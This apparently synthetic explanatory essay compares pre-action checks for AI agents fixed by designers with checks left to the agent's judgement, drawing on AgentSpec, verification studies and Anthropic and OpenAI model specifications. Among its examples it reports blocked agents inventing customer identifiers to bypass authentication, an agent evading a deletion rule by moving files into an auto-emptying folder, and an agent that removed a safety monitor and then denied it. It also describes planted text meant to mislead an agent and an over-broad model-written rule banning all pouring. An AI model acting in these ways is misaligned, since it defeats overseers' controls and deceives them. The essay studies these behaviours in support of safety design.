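# Who Should Decide What an AI Agent Checks Before It Acts: Its Designers or the Agent

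## What a check before acting consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. An agent can search a folder, send a message, change a customer's record or pay an invoice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a language model that reasons, the tools through which it acts, and the instructions that define how it should behave. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. The designers are the people who build the model, the product around it or the tools it uses, before the task begins. Some of an agent's actions are hard to reverse, so it often ought to find something out before acting. It is an open question whether the designers should decide in advance what the agent must find out, or the agent should decide during the task.

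Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The agent could check only the file names before it starts deleting. It could read the date on each document and delete everything older than three years. It could also check whether each document has a backup, whether anyone has opened it lately, and whether it belongs to the user or a colleague. The request doesn't specify which of these to check, or even what "old" means. A ten-year-old lease that is still in force is old by its date but still badly needed.

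In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software robot ordered to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but its owner then discovers that it deleted irreplaceable files without copying them to tape. The robot followed its order exactly, but it should have checked whether the files could be replaced before deleting them.

### Reading, writing and undoing

A read action only retrieves information, such as by listing a folder, opening a document or requesting records from the backup service. A write action changes something outside the agent, such as by deleting, moving or sending a file. Software can often tell the two apart without any judgement. In AppWorld, a test environment of simulated everyday apps, *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classifies actions by the type of web request, so every request that posts, replaces or deletes data counts as a write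 action. Where tools aren't marked this way, a language model sorts them once, from their descriptions.

A consequential action is a write action that is hard or impossible to undo. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any tool call that changes an application's state or has effects outside it. Moving a document to a recycle bin that keeps it for a month is hardly consequential, but emptying the bin is. The same delete command can be undone on a drive with nightly snapshots but not on a drive without them, so the agent may have to look up whether an action is consequential.

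A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. When an agent deletes files to free up space for a user, for example, the side effects could include a dead link in a colleague's report or the loss of the only copy of a contract.

An agent can't always look at everything first and decide afterwards, because reading can itself do harm. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests agents on office tasks in which policy forbids opening certain records until some condition holds. In one task, an agent must pay an invoice to a new recipient, and it may open the recipient's confidential bank details only after confirming that the company has verified the recipient. An agent can correctly refuse the payment and still have broken the policy by reading those details too early. Similarly, an agent that opens every file in a personnel folder to see whether anyone still needs the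 folder has done damage before it deletes anything.

### Where preconditions come from

A precondition is a fact that must hold for an action to work or to be acceptable. The term comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, and in particular from STRIPS, a program for robots that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) introduced in *STRIPS*. A technical note from the year before, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), describes each action by its name and parameters, a precondition written as a logical formula, and its effects. The precondition for pushing an object from one place to another is that the robot and the object are both at the starting place. The effects are given as a list of statements to add to the program's model of the world and a list of statements to remove from it. Everything on neither list stays unchanged.

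Deletion fits this form. The precondition of delete(*f*) is that document *f* exists and the agent has write access to its folder. The action removes the statement "*f* exists" and adds the statement "the space *f* took up is free". A planner could use this correct description and still destroy the only copy of a contract, because a precondition of this kind covers only whether the action will work.

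Weld and Etzioni supplied the other half, whether the action is acceptable. They gave the designer a command, dont-disturb, which takes a logical sentence *C* and forbids the agent to make it false. For the disk example *C* is

written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)

or in words: anything that is a file now must either remain a file or have a copy on tape. Formally, for every instance of *C* that holds in the starting state *W*₀, the same instance must hold in the state *W*ⱼ after each action *j* of the plan. Deleting a file makes the right-hand half false, so the plan is safe only if the left-hand half is true. When the planner considers deleting a paper that has no copy on tape, it has two ways out: drop the deletion, or archive the paper first. The constraint also outranks the user. If the only way to free the space is to delete valuable files without a copy, Weld and Etzioni want the agent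 to refuse.

Their planner never has to look anything up because they assume, as classical planning did, that the agent starts with complete and correct information about the world, including which files are on tape. An agent on a real drive lacks this information. It has to run a read action to learn whether a backup exists, and someone has to have thought of backups beforehand, because no one can list every precondition of a real action. A pre-action check fills this gap by finding out one or more facts before an action, and the result determines whether the action goes ahead.

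### The four parts

Designers already write such checks in parts. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that constrain agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. In one example, a user tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new employee might also be called Bob. The rule runs before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, holds the transfer until the user confirms it.

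The condition in that rule specifies both which fact to consult and which value of that fact is good enough. Counting these separately gives four parts.

The trigger determines which actions require a check. In the document example, it might be every deletion, every permanent deletion, or any deletion of more than fifty files at once. A trigger that is too narrow misses damaging actions, while one that is too broad makes the agent run needless checks, such as whether a temporary file it just created is backed up.

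The scope of a check determines which facts the agent or the software consults, such as whether a document has a backup, when somebody last opened it, and who owns it.

The pass rule determines which findings let the action go ahead. For example, a rule might allow an agent to delete a document if it has a backup less than a week old, nobody has opened it for a year, and the user owns it. The rule also has to cover the case in which the backup server does not respond, because a rule that counts no response as a pass is barely a check. Zhao and Lin distinguish evidence that warrants "allow", "deny" or "unknown", and they use "unknown" for cases in which acting would be premature.

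Enforcement stops an action that fails the check. Software outside the agent can do this by blocking the delete command. Enforcement can also depend entirely on the agent's own restraint, as when the only safeguard is an instruction to look for backups.

An experiment by Zhao and Lin shows why scope should be treated as a separate part of a check. They wrote two versions of each task, with the same request but different underlying records, so that the request was authorised only in the first. To succeed, an agent had to do the work in the first version and cause no harm in the second, where harm included forbidden reads. On twelve tasks with restricted records, the success rates of four models ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%. Zhao and Lin then added a short checklist of the policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether the conditions held. Success rates rose to between 97.2%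 and 100%. The models could apply the pass rule but had lacked the scope. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but the improvement was large and appeared in all four models.

Even a check with the right scope does not guarantee a good decision, since an agent can fail to use what it has seen. Jiang and colleagues sorted 30 failed AppWorld runs by cause and attributed 11 to missing facts, which the agent never looked up, and 10 to overlooked facts, which it saw earlier but did not use. An agent may overlook a fact because it appeared in a long response many steps back. In the document example, an agent might list the folder, receive a line marking one file as the only signed copy, and delete that file twenty steps later, an error that a longer list of things to look up would not have prevented.

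### Who settles each part

"The designers" are at least three parties. The model developer trains the model and shapes its general habits. The product builder puts the model into an application, writes its instructions and connects it to a company's systems. The tool maker writes the delete function that the agent calls. Model developers make some of these distinctions themselves. Anthropic distinguishes itself from the "operators" who build on its models and from end users, and OpenAI's description of its Model Spec lists OpenAI, developers and users as separate sources of instructions.

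These parties know different things. The tool maker knows whether the delete function erases files permanently or moves them to a recycle bin. The product builder may know that the company backs up one drive and not another. The model developer knows neither, but can train a model to check both. All three are badly placed to know whether the old lease is still in force, but the user can say, and so can the agent after reading the lease.

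Existing systems split the parts among these parties differently. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting agents to tools, describes a version of the document example. A tool maker can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and the standard treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. When a user asks for a clean-up of old files and the agent tries to use the delete tool, the product builder's program shows a dialog listing the files to be deleted, and the user decides whether to proceed. The labels are only hints, since a tool maker can mislabel a tool, and the project states explicitly that they enforce nothing. The OpenAI guide recommends that the product builder, rather than the tool maker, rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how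 much money is at stake. The rating can then trigger a pause for further checks.

Jiang and colleagues leave much more to a model. Their software requires a check before every write action. A second agent receives the proposed action, searches the earlier steps for facts the main agent overlooked, runs its own read actions to find missing facts, and approves or rejects the action. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea of a precondition directly from STRIPS and leaves less to the model. Before each state-changing step in a routine computer task, a model reads the screen and answers whether the step should run now. Software blocks the step if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold the designers set beforehand, and the task can then pass to a more general agent or to a person.

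| System | Trigger | Scope | Pass rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion dialog (Model Context Protocol) | Tool maker's label, applied by the product builder | Product builder: the files about to go | User | Product builder's program |
| Bank-transfer rule (Wang and colleagues) | Author of the rule | Author of the rule | Author of the rule; the user for recipients outside the family | Software outside the agent |
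| ACCORD (Jiang and colleagues) | Designers: every write action | Second agent | Second agent, with a short checklist | Software outside the agent |
| Step verifier (Suh and colleagues) | Designers: every state-changing step | Designers: the task, the step, the screen, earlier steps | A model's estimate against the designers' threshold | Software outside the agent |

Either the designers or the agent could decide each of the four parts of a check, which gives sixteen possible arrangements. "Let the designers decide" and "let the agent decide" are two of them. Someone can consistently want software to block every unchecked deletion and also want the agent to choose which facts to consult.

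### Being allowed to act and knowing enough to act

A check is different from permission, though the two are easy to confuse. If the user owns a folder and the drive's access controls let the agent delete from it, the agent has permission to delete but may not know whether a backup exists.

Lin and colleagues make the point with a refund. An agent has to refund charge C2, provided that it duplicates another charge and qualifies for a refund. It looks up charge C1, sees a matching amount, and refunds C2. The refund may be permitted, go through and be for the right sum, yet nothing the agent looked up established those facts about C2. Their test for a supported action *a* is

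Supported(*a*) ⟺ every requirement *r* in *R*(*a*) is established before *a*

where *R*(*a*) is the set of facts the action requires. A lucky guess fails this test even when it does no harm, which is reasonable, because an agent that guesses about backups will sooner or later delete a document that has none.

An agent can also establish the relevant facts without having permission to act. It might be certain that a document is obsolete and backed up, but still not be entitled to delete it because it belongs to a colleague who never agreed. Zhao and Lin note that a company's agent typically has far wider access than any one person who gives it orders, so a command's success is weak evidence that the user was allowed to issue it. A check can include permission among the facts it covers, but having permission doesn't establish the others.

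### Four views

Supporters of fixed checks hold that designers should write the trigger, the scope and the pass rule in advance and have software enforce them. Supporters of the agent's judgement hold that the agent should decide at the time what is worth knowing. It would weigh the time and effort of looking against the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a fact is learned first. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes a similar choice for a model's behaviour in general, between clear rules with decision procedures and cultivating good judgement. Another proposal penalises side effects instead of listing facts to check. It uses an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world or what can still be done in it. Supporters of a divided choice would assign the four parts of a check to different parties.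 For instance, designers could fix the trigger and the enforcement while the agent fills in the scope.

The disagreement is largely empirical. The usefulness of fixed checks depends heavily on whether anyone can list the relevant facts before knowing the task. The agent's judgement is of little use if agents don't look for those facts unprompted, and controlled tests can measure whether they do. Accidents with deployed agents provide evidence on both questions, since they show whether a designer could have named the crucial fact beforehand. The record of human experts is also relevant to both, because their employers have had to choose between fixed procedures and discretion too.

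## The case for checks fixed by designers

Many supporters of checks fixed in advance by designers work on runtime verification, a branch of computer science in which a monitor compares each step of a running program with a specification. Wang and colleagues applied the method to AI agents with AgentSpec. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) argues that a lightweight, deterministic check before an action takes effect is an effective and underused form of oversight. A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same action in the same circumstances.

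Microsoft partly shares this view. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft for its own models. The code should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if a rule protects files that have no backup, and only those files are large enough to free up the user's disk, the agent should leave the disk full.

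### A rule for deleting documents

For the user who wants old documents deleted, a designer might write this rule in AgentSpec's language:

```
rule @no_backup
trigger delete_file
check
  !has_recent_backup
enforce
  stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent tries to delete a file, AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs and evaluates has_recent_backup, a short function that the designer has to supply. This function would check the backup service and return "true" only if a copy of the file less than a week old exists. Otherwise, the condition "not has_recent_backup" holds, and the rule ends the task without deleting the file.

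A rule fires only if all of its conditions are met. Suppose the designer wants to protect files that have no backup, files that someone opened recently, and files that belong to a colleague. One rule with all three conditions would protect only the files that meet all three, so the designer needs three rules. Separate rules also allow different responses. Besides stopping the task, a rule can ask the user to confirm, run an action the designer chose in advance, or tell the model to reconsider. For example, the software might copy a file that has no backup but ask the user about one that was opened recently. Telling the model to reconsider hands the decision back to the agent, which supporters of fixed checks want to avoid.

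Conditions in AgentSpec are either true or false, so has_recent_backup should return "false" when the backup service is down. Suh and colleagues made the opposite choice in their step verifier, which lets a step go ahead if its model outputs neither yes nor no.

These rules add almost nothing to an agent's running time. For agents that write and run code, evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average, and finishing a task took 25.4 seconds on average.

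### Why settle the check beforehand

Designers can read a fixed check and test it before anyone's files are at risk, for example by running the backup rule on a thousand invented files and counting its mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested rules on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out 78.57% of the dangerous instructions involving breakage, the worst of ten categories. With rules, it carried out none in any category. One rule let the robot pour only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, so it could water a houseplant but not a laptop. That rule alone covered 96 of the 250 risky scenarios. The experiments are less useful for judging deletion rules, because the coding agent they tested refused all thirty requests to delete sensitive files and no deletion rule was triggered.

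A rule that people can read may still be the wrong rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes specification as the main bottleneck. It cites a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The grammar was correct in 96.1% of the translations and the meaning in only 24.8%. A checker that works from a mistaken specification can approve an unsafe plan and so create false confidence. A person reading a seven-line rule about backups has a much easier task than GPT-4o had, but the risk of a mistake grows with the number and complexity of the rules.

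Fixed checks also make responsibility easier to trace. If a contract disappears, an investigator can find out which rule ran, what the backup service returned and who decided that a week-old copy was good enough. Althoubi argues that because the verdict of a deterministic check depends only on the action and its environment, a reviewer can see exactly why the software blocked something. If the agent had chosen what to look up, the investigator would have to rely largely on its account of why it checked the file's date and not its backups.

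Checks fixed by designers can also protect against manipulation. An agent that reads documents may encounter hostile text written by strangers. A file could contain the sentence "everything in this folder is obsolete and safe to delete", and an agent that weighs the evidence for itself might believe it. The has_recent_backup function queries the backup service and never opens the file, so the sentence can't change the result. This protection holds only if the agent can't alter the backup records and no language model interprets the evidence to reach the verdict. The step verifier of Suh and colleagues fails the second condition because its model reads the screen, including anything a stranger has put there.

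There is little direct evidence on manipulation. Althoubi assumes a buggy agent, not a malicious one. Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems by the kinds of threat their evaluations covered. Only Meta's LlamaFirewall was explicitly tested against adversaries. It cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. But LlamaFirewall combines code analysis with models that look for suspicious prompts and reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate what fixed rules contribute. The argument from manipulation is convincing as engineering, but nobody has properly measured the effect in this setting.

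Finally, a fixed check does not depend on the judgment of the agent it checks. Companies seldom let employees approve their own payment requests, even employees they trust. Althoubi argues that a model cannot reliably catch its own mistakes by introspection, and Dantas and colleagues add that a model that can produce an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticise it. Even if agents are usually careful, designers can't tell beforehand which of ten thousand runs will be the careless one, and a check that takes three milliseconds can be applied to every run.

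### Before the plan, before the action, or afterwards

Designers must also choose when a check runs. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues classify, 15 run checks before the agent starts, 8 before each action, and 6 after the task has ended. The other 9 have no defined time for checks.

Software that checks an agent's whole plan can reject it before anything changes. For example, if the agent submits a list of 412 files to delete, the software can find that file 300 has no backup and refuse the list. One system in the survey, AgentProof, checks the graph of steps a designer has laid out for an agent. Among 18 such workflows, it found structural defects in 27% and violations of a human-approval rule in 55%. It can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But the method needs a complete plan, and most agents choose their next step only after seeing the result of the last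 one.

AgentSpec checks each action just before it runs, which suits agents that plan as they go. But it can't take account of actions the agent has not proposed yet. It would let the agent delete 299 of a project's files before blocking the 300th deletion, leaving the user with a partly deleted project.

A check after the task can help an auditor, or a designer writing the next rule, but it can't restore a permanently deleted file. Suh and colleagues point out that checks made before later steps can do some of the same work. The conditions for one step usually include the intended result of the step before, so a check before the second step also catches a failure of the first. Suppose an agent copies a document to the backup drive, the copy fails without an error message, and the agent then tries to delete the original. A check before the deletion will find that no copy exists. Only the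 last action of a task has no later check to catch its failure.

### The price of refusing when unsure

A strict check prevents damage by refusing actions, including some that would have been harmless. Althoubi measured this trade-off for shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and code edits.

In the study, a verifier inspects a proposed action and the current state of the machine, then admits or refuses the action. Althoubi fixes the intended effect, or target *T*, before anything runs. *R* is the action's actual effect. The action succeeds if *R* matches *T*. It fails cleanly if the software refuses it or it has no effect, in which case the agent learns of the failure and can try again. It fails silently if it takes effect but *R* differs from *T* and no error appears. Fixing *T* beforehand lets the study count silent failures, which in ordinary use surface late or never.

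A threshold *θ* sets how much evidence the verifier demands. Each value of *θ* yields two numbers: app(*θ*), the share of all actions that the verifier admits and that turn out correct, and safe(*θ*), which is one minus the share of silent failures among admitted actions. The designer picks a minimum level of safety *s* and then chooses *θ* to

maximise app(*θ*) subject to safe(*θ*) ≥ *s*

A verifier that refuses everything is perfectly safe and has an app(*θ*) of zero.

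Althoubi assembled 9,930 shell commands, covering 482 tools, to test a verifier. One fifth were valid commands from a hand-maintained collection. Each of the rest contained one of four errors: a program that does not exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option or an invalid short option. The verifier ran the shell's own syntax check, looked for the program on the machine, and compared each option with the tool's help text. The first two checks caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Adding the third raised the share caught to 95.8%, but the verifier then also rejected 10.0% of valid commands. All 198 of these false alarms involved real options that the software had failed to extract from the help text.

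Althoubi then had the verifier abstain, and so allow the command, when an option had the ambiguous form of a single dash followed by several characters. False alarms fell to 7.0%. The share of errors caught did not change, but it could not have fallen, because none of the errors in the benchmark took that form.

The code-editing experiment covered 640 edits to 224 files. Before applying each edit, Althoubi altered the file slightly, as a colleague might in the meantime, for example by adding a line near the top or changing the indentation. The outcome depended heavily on how the edit identified the passage to change.

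| How the edit identifies its target | Correct edits after the file changed | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Edits that named a whole function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unaltered files, because some files contained two functions with the same name. Closest matching also did much worse when one edit touched several places, with silent failures rising to 39.3%.

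Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, first looks for a single exact match, then for a single match that ignores spacing. If both fail, it accepts an approximate match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next-best match by at least 0.20. Otherwise it rejects the edit. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but its strict rules also meant that it applied only 51% of single-place edits to altered files, compared with 98% for closest matching.

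These numbers concern programmers' tools, but the lesson also applies to documents. An agent that asks a tool to delete "the twelfth file in the folder" will delete the wrong one if somebody has added a file since the agent last looked, and the tool will report success. If the command must also include the file's name and a fingerprint of its contents, software can compare them with the file it is about to delete. Designers can therefore write checks and also build tools that require the information those checks need.

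### Too many stops

One objection to fixed checks is that they stop too many good actions. In the household experiments by Wang and colleagues, the rules reduced the share of safe tasks that the robot completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in thirteen successes. Rules written by a model were sometimes cruder. When OpenAI's o1 was told to prevent unsafe pouring, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering houseplants.

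The damage can be worse when a check leaves the decision to a person. Someone who sees many needless requests for approval may start approving them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue, and the requests then protect nothing. The coding experiments by Wang and colleagues give some idea of how this could happen. Their rules held 333 programs for inspection, and the inspectors let 58 of them (17%) run because they were harmless. All 58 came from four of the 25 risk categories, and in those four the inspectors approved every held program. The inspectors were the researchers themselves, who examined each case carefully, but an office worker who has approved 24 harmless requests of the same kind has a good reason to skim the next one.

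The share of needless alarms would probably be far higher in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues gave the agent dangerous instructions. Althoubi's figures allow a rough estimate. If an agent issued 10,000 commands and one in a hundred were invalid, the full verifier, which catches 95.8% of errors and rejects 10.0% of valid commands, would flag about 96 invalid commands and 990 valid ones. Ten of every eleven alarms would then be false. In Althoubi's benchmark, 97.5% of alarms were correct because four fifths of the commands were invalid. All 42 commands that Althoubi took from a Claude model were valid, which suggests that real agents issue far fewer invalid commands, though the sample is small.

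Defenders of fixed checks reply that designers can calibrate them, for example by letting only checks that are almost never wrong block a command. In the version Althoubi recommends for actual use, only the syntax and program checks block commands, while a doubtful option sends the agent a warning without interrupting anyone. Among the 10,000 commands above, this gate would block about 50 of the invalid ones and no valid ones. The program check can fail to recognize shortcuts that a user has defined, but the gate would still give people little reason to stop reading.

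Suh and colleagues calibrate a check that has no infallible core. Their step verifier works from the probabilities that its model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no":

*p*(no) = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

To choose the threshold *θ* at which *p*(no) blocks a step, the designers first run the verifier in what Suh and colleagues call shadow mode, in which it records its verdicts but blocks nothing. They then look at the runs that succeeded. Any step in those runs that the verifier would have blocked counts as a wrong block. If the designers can tolerate wrong blocks in a share *ε* of successful runs, they take the lowest threshold that stays within this limit:

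*θ*\* = min { *θ* : WBR(*θ*) ≤ *ε* }

WBR(*θ*) is the share of successful runs with at least one wrong block. The best choice is the lowest threshold that keeps this share within the limit, because it catches as many failures as the limit allows.

Suh and colleagues tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen family at a threshold of 0.78. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs in any setting. But when the researchers changed the starting conditions so that 24 steps should no longer have run, it let 17 of them (70.8%) through. Qwen3.8-27B let 6 (25%) through and wrongly interrupted between 9.4% and 25% of correct runs. Twenty-four steps are too few for precise rates, but the results suggest that a verifier that rarely interrupts can miss most of the steps it should stop.

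Suh and colleagues accept this deliberately. Someone who automates a repetitive task expects it to run without interruption, so they treat a wrong block as worse than a wrong pass, provided that separate safeguards cover irreversible actions such as payments. When an agent permanently deletes documents, a wrong pass is worse, because a needless question takes a few seconds and a deleted contract may be gone for good. Calibration therefore answers the objection only if designers set the limit separately for each kind of action. Even then the trade-off remains, and with the weaker verifier there may be no acceptable setting.

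### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A verifier tests only the conditions someone has given it. Althoubi says that the verifier cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect, such as one that deletes the only copy of a contract. The rules that o1 wrote for Wang and colleagues show the same weakness on a smaller scale. They caught 87.26% of risky programs, but some covered only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples and missed similar ones.

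Even for a familiar action, designing a check can take some thought. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) studied agents whose tools time out after doing their work. An agent that sends a welcome message and receives no confirmation may send it again. The researchers' software prevents this by checking the actual state of the system before any retry. Designers have to write each check for its task, because one that confirms only that an invoice record exists would accept a record with the wrong amount. Mansoor and colleagues concede that software can't infer such conditions from a tool's interface, so each task takes engineering effort. The qualification problem, as AI researchers call it, is whether designers could ever list all the relevant conditions.

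Supporters of fixed checks reply that even an incomplete list of checks stops known errors. Designers can know that a customer should receive a welcome message once without foreseeing everything that could go wrong with it. In simulated tests with a Gemini model, the check before retrying significantly reduced duplicate actions, while about as many tasks succeeded as before. A backup rule would likewise prevent one well-known kind of loss, even if it didn't prevent a colleague's links from breaking. Althoubi adds that when quick checks catch simple errors, slower methods such as human review can be reserved for judging whether an action makes sense.

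This reply is sound as long as a blocked agent stops or finds an acceptable alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which blocked agents often did neither. The researchers tested agents on customer-service tasks and blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When one route was blocked, they tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past an authentication step. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax. They give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single, unreplicated study of two fairly small models.

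Much seems to depend on what happens after a refusal. Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers the model towards a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. In the document example, the software could offer to archive a file that has no backup.

Microsoft's clause about failing a task matters most when no permitted action will do the job. An agent that can't delete a file might move it to a temporary folder that the system empties every night. The rule on delete_file would never fire, but the file would be gone by morning. A designer can extend the rule to cover moves, but the agent may find another route. Microsoft's draft would have the model give up instead, but safety would then depend on the model's restraint, which fixed checks were supposed to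 make unnecessary.

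## The case for letting the agent decide what to check

An agent can obey a rule against deleting protected files and still defeat its purpose by moving one into a folder that the system empties every night. Supporters of letting the agent decide would rather it understood the reason for the rule. Such an agent would realise without being told that a contract might be the only copy. It might also open a ten-year-old lease, find that it runs for another five years, and keep it, even though a rule about backups would have allowed the agent to delete it.

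Anthropic and OpenAI both hold versions of this view, and Anthropic goes further.

### What the two companies ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude generally favors good values and judgement over strict rules. Anthropic grants that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate. But people who write rules can't foresee every situation, and a model that follows rules rigidly will sometimes do harm. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself".

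Anthropic gives two reasons. First, it considers Claude highly capable and compares it to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgement instead of following rigid checklists. This comparison is open to dispute, since airline captains are senior professionals and use checklists every day. Second, Anthropic believes that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often changes the model's broader picture of itself. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. A model trained to ask about backups before every deletion might likewise learn to ask without regard for the answer. Anthropic offers this as its present understanding, so it's better to treat it as a hypothesis than as a finding.

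Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. The company now thinks a model has to know the reasons behind a principle to apply it in a situation nobody described.

Anthropic also names three conditions under which rules make more sense: errors would be so severe that predictability becomes critical, individual judgement may not be robust enough, or people would have an incentive to manipulate the agent if it had no firm commitment. Permanently deleting documents plausibly meets all three, because the loss can't be undone, the agent may judge backups poorly, and a stranger can plant a false sentence in a file to mislead it. Someone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning could still want a fixed check before permanent deletion.

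None of Anthropic's seven absolute rules for Claude, which it calls hard constraints, prescribes a check before acting. They cover matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on power grids and undermining human oversight of AI. Even these rules apply only when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an action falls into a forbidden category. Anthropic leaves unclear cases to Claude's judgement. But it also wants Claude to follow a product builder's instructions, even unexplained ones, if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. If a product builder writes "query the backup service before every deletion", Claude should run that query every time. Anthropic's preference for judgement therefore mostly matters where nobody has prescribed a check.

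OpenAI moved in the same direction on 29 October 2026, when it released a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. Constantin (2026) sums this up in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* as grasping what people want rather than obeying word for word.

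OpenAI sets a limit on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the company's criticism of two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally, so it is least useful in cases its users did not anticipate. The other "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", substituting its own judgement for the person's. OpenAI wants its models to raise overlooked consequences and then let the person choose. An agent that finds the lease still in force should therefore tell the user rather than silently keep the lease, assuming the user would approve.

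The new version also tells models not to get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This rule covers the folder that empties automatically overnight. A model that understands why the restriction exists can recognise most other indirect routes too.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, still sees a large difference between the companies. He describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Only seven months before the update, OpenAI defended explicit policies at length in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It argued that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable. It also pointed out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the model. For example, even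 a more capable model doesn't know which drives the company backs up unless it looks or somebody tells it.

### Pausing, asking and irreversible actions

Both companies let the model decide, within limits, when to stop and ask, and both worry about too many questions as well as too few. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it treats needless questions during simple agent tasks as a sign of overcaution and says an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. It also doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks for them. Most clean-ups of old documents fall between simple tasks and dangerous ones, so the agent has to judge whether to ask.

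Anthropic gives Claude less discretion over stopping. If the company itself asks Claude to pause or stop an action, Claude should comply, and say so if it disagrees. Anthropic reasons that stopping is rarely harmful and that being able to stop a model is an important safety mechanism.

Under OpenAI's new guidance on context, a model should disclose its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when the action is expensive, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. One example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying if the recipient's bank details have changed. The agent can do this only if it compares the bank details on each bill with those on earlier bills.

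The same guidance warns that a model shouldn't use what it already knows about a user merely because the information is available. It should consider whether the information might be outdated or misunderstood, and keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. A one-off request doesn't establish a lasting preference. If a user asked the agent last month to delete all 2019 invoices, the agent shouldn't conclude that it can delete the 2019 contracts too. Cornelißen adds that inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

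In an earlier version of the Spec, published in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) suggested precautions for irreversible actions that a model could choose from. The model could back up the current state, try a dry run first, or record what it did and how to reverse it. In one example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI's preferred response is to show the user the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

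That version also required an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of which goals the agent could pursue on its own, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause. A product's design could settle these points, or the agent could propose terms at the start of a task. OpenAI warned that overly narrow limits could cause approval fatigue, as fixed checks can.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version of the Model Spec expands the guidance on controlling side effects. But the version also lowers that guidance from a root-level principle, which no user or product builder can override, to a user-level one, which a user can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it made no functional difference according to an AI model he consulted. On paper, at least, a user who says "just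 delete everything and don't ask" can now override the precautions more easily.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI tested its later GPT-5 models against an earlier version of the Spec and found compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. The tests covered the whole Spec, including honesty and sensitive topics, so the rate for irreversible actions could be higher or lower. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

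### What a fact is worth

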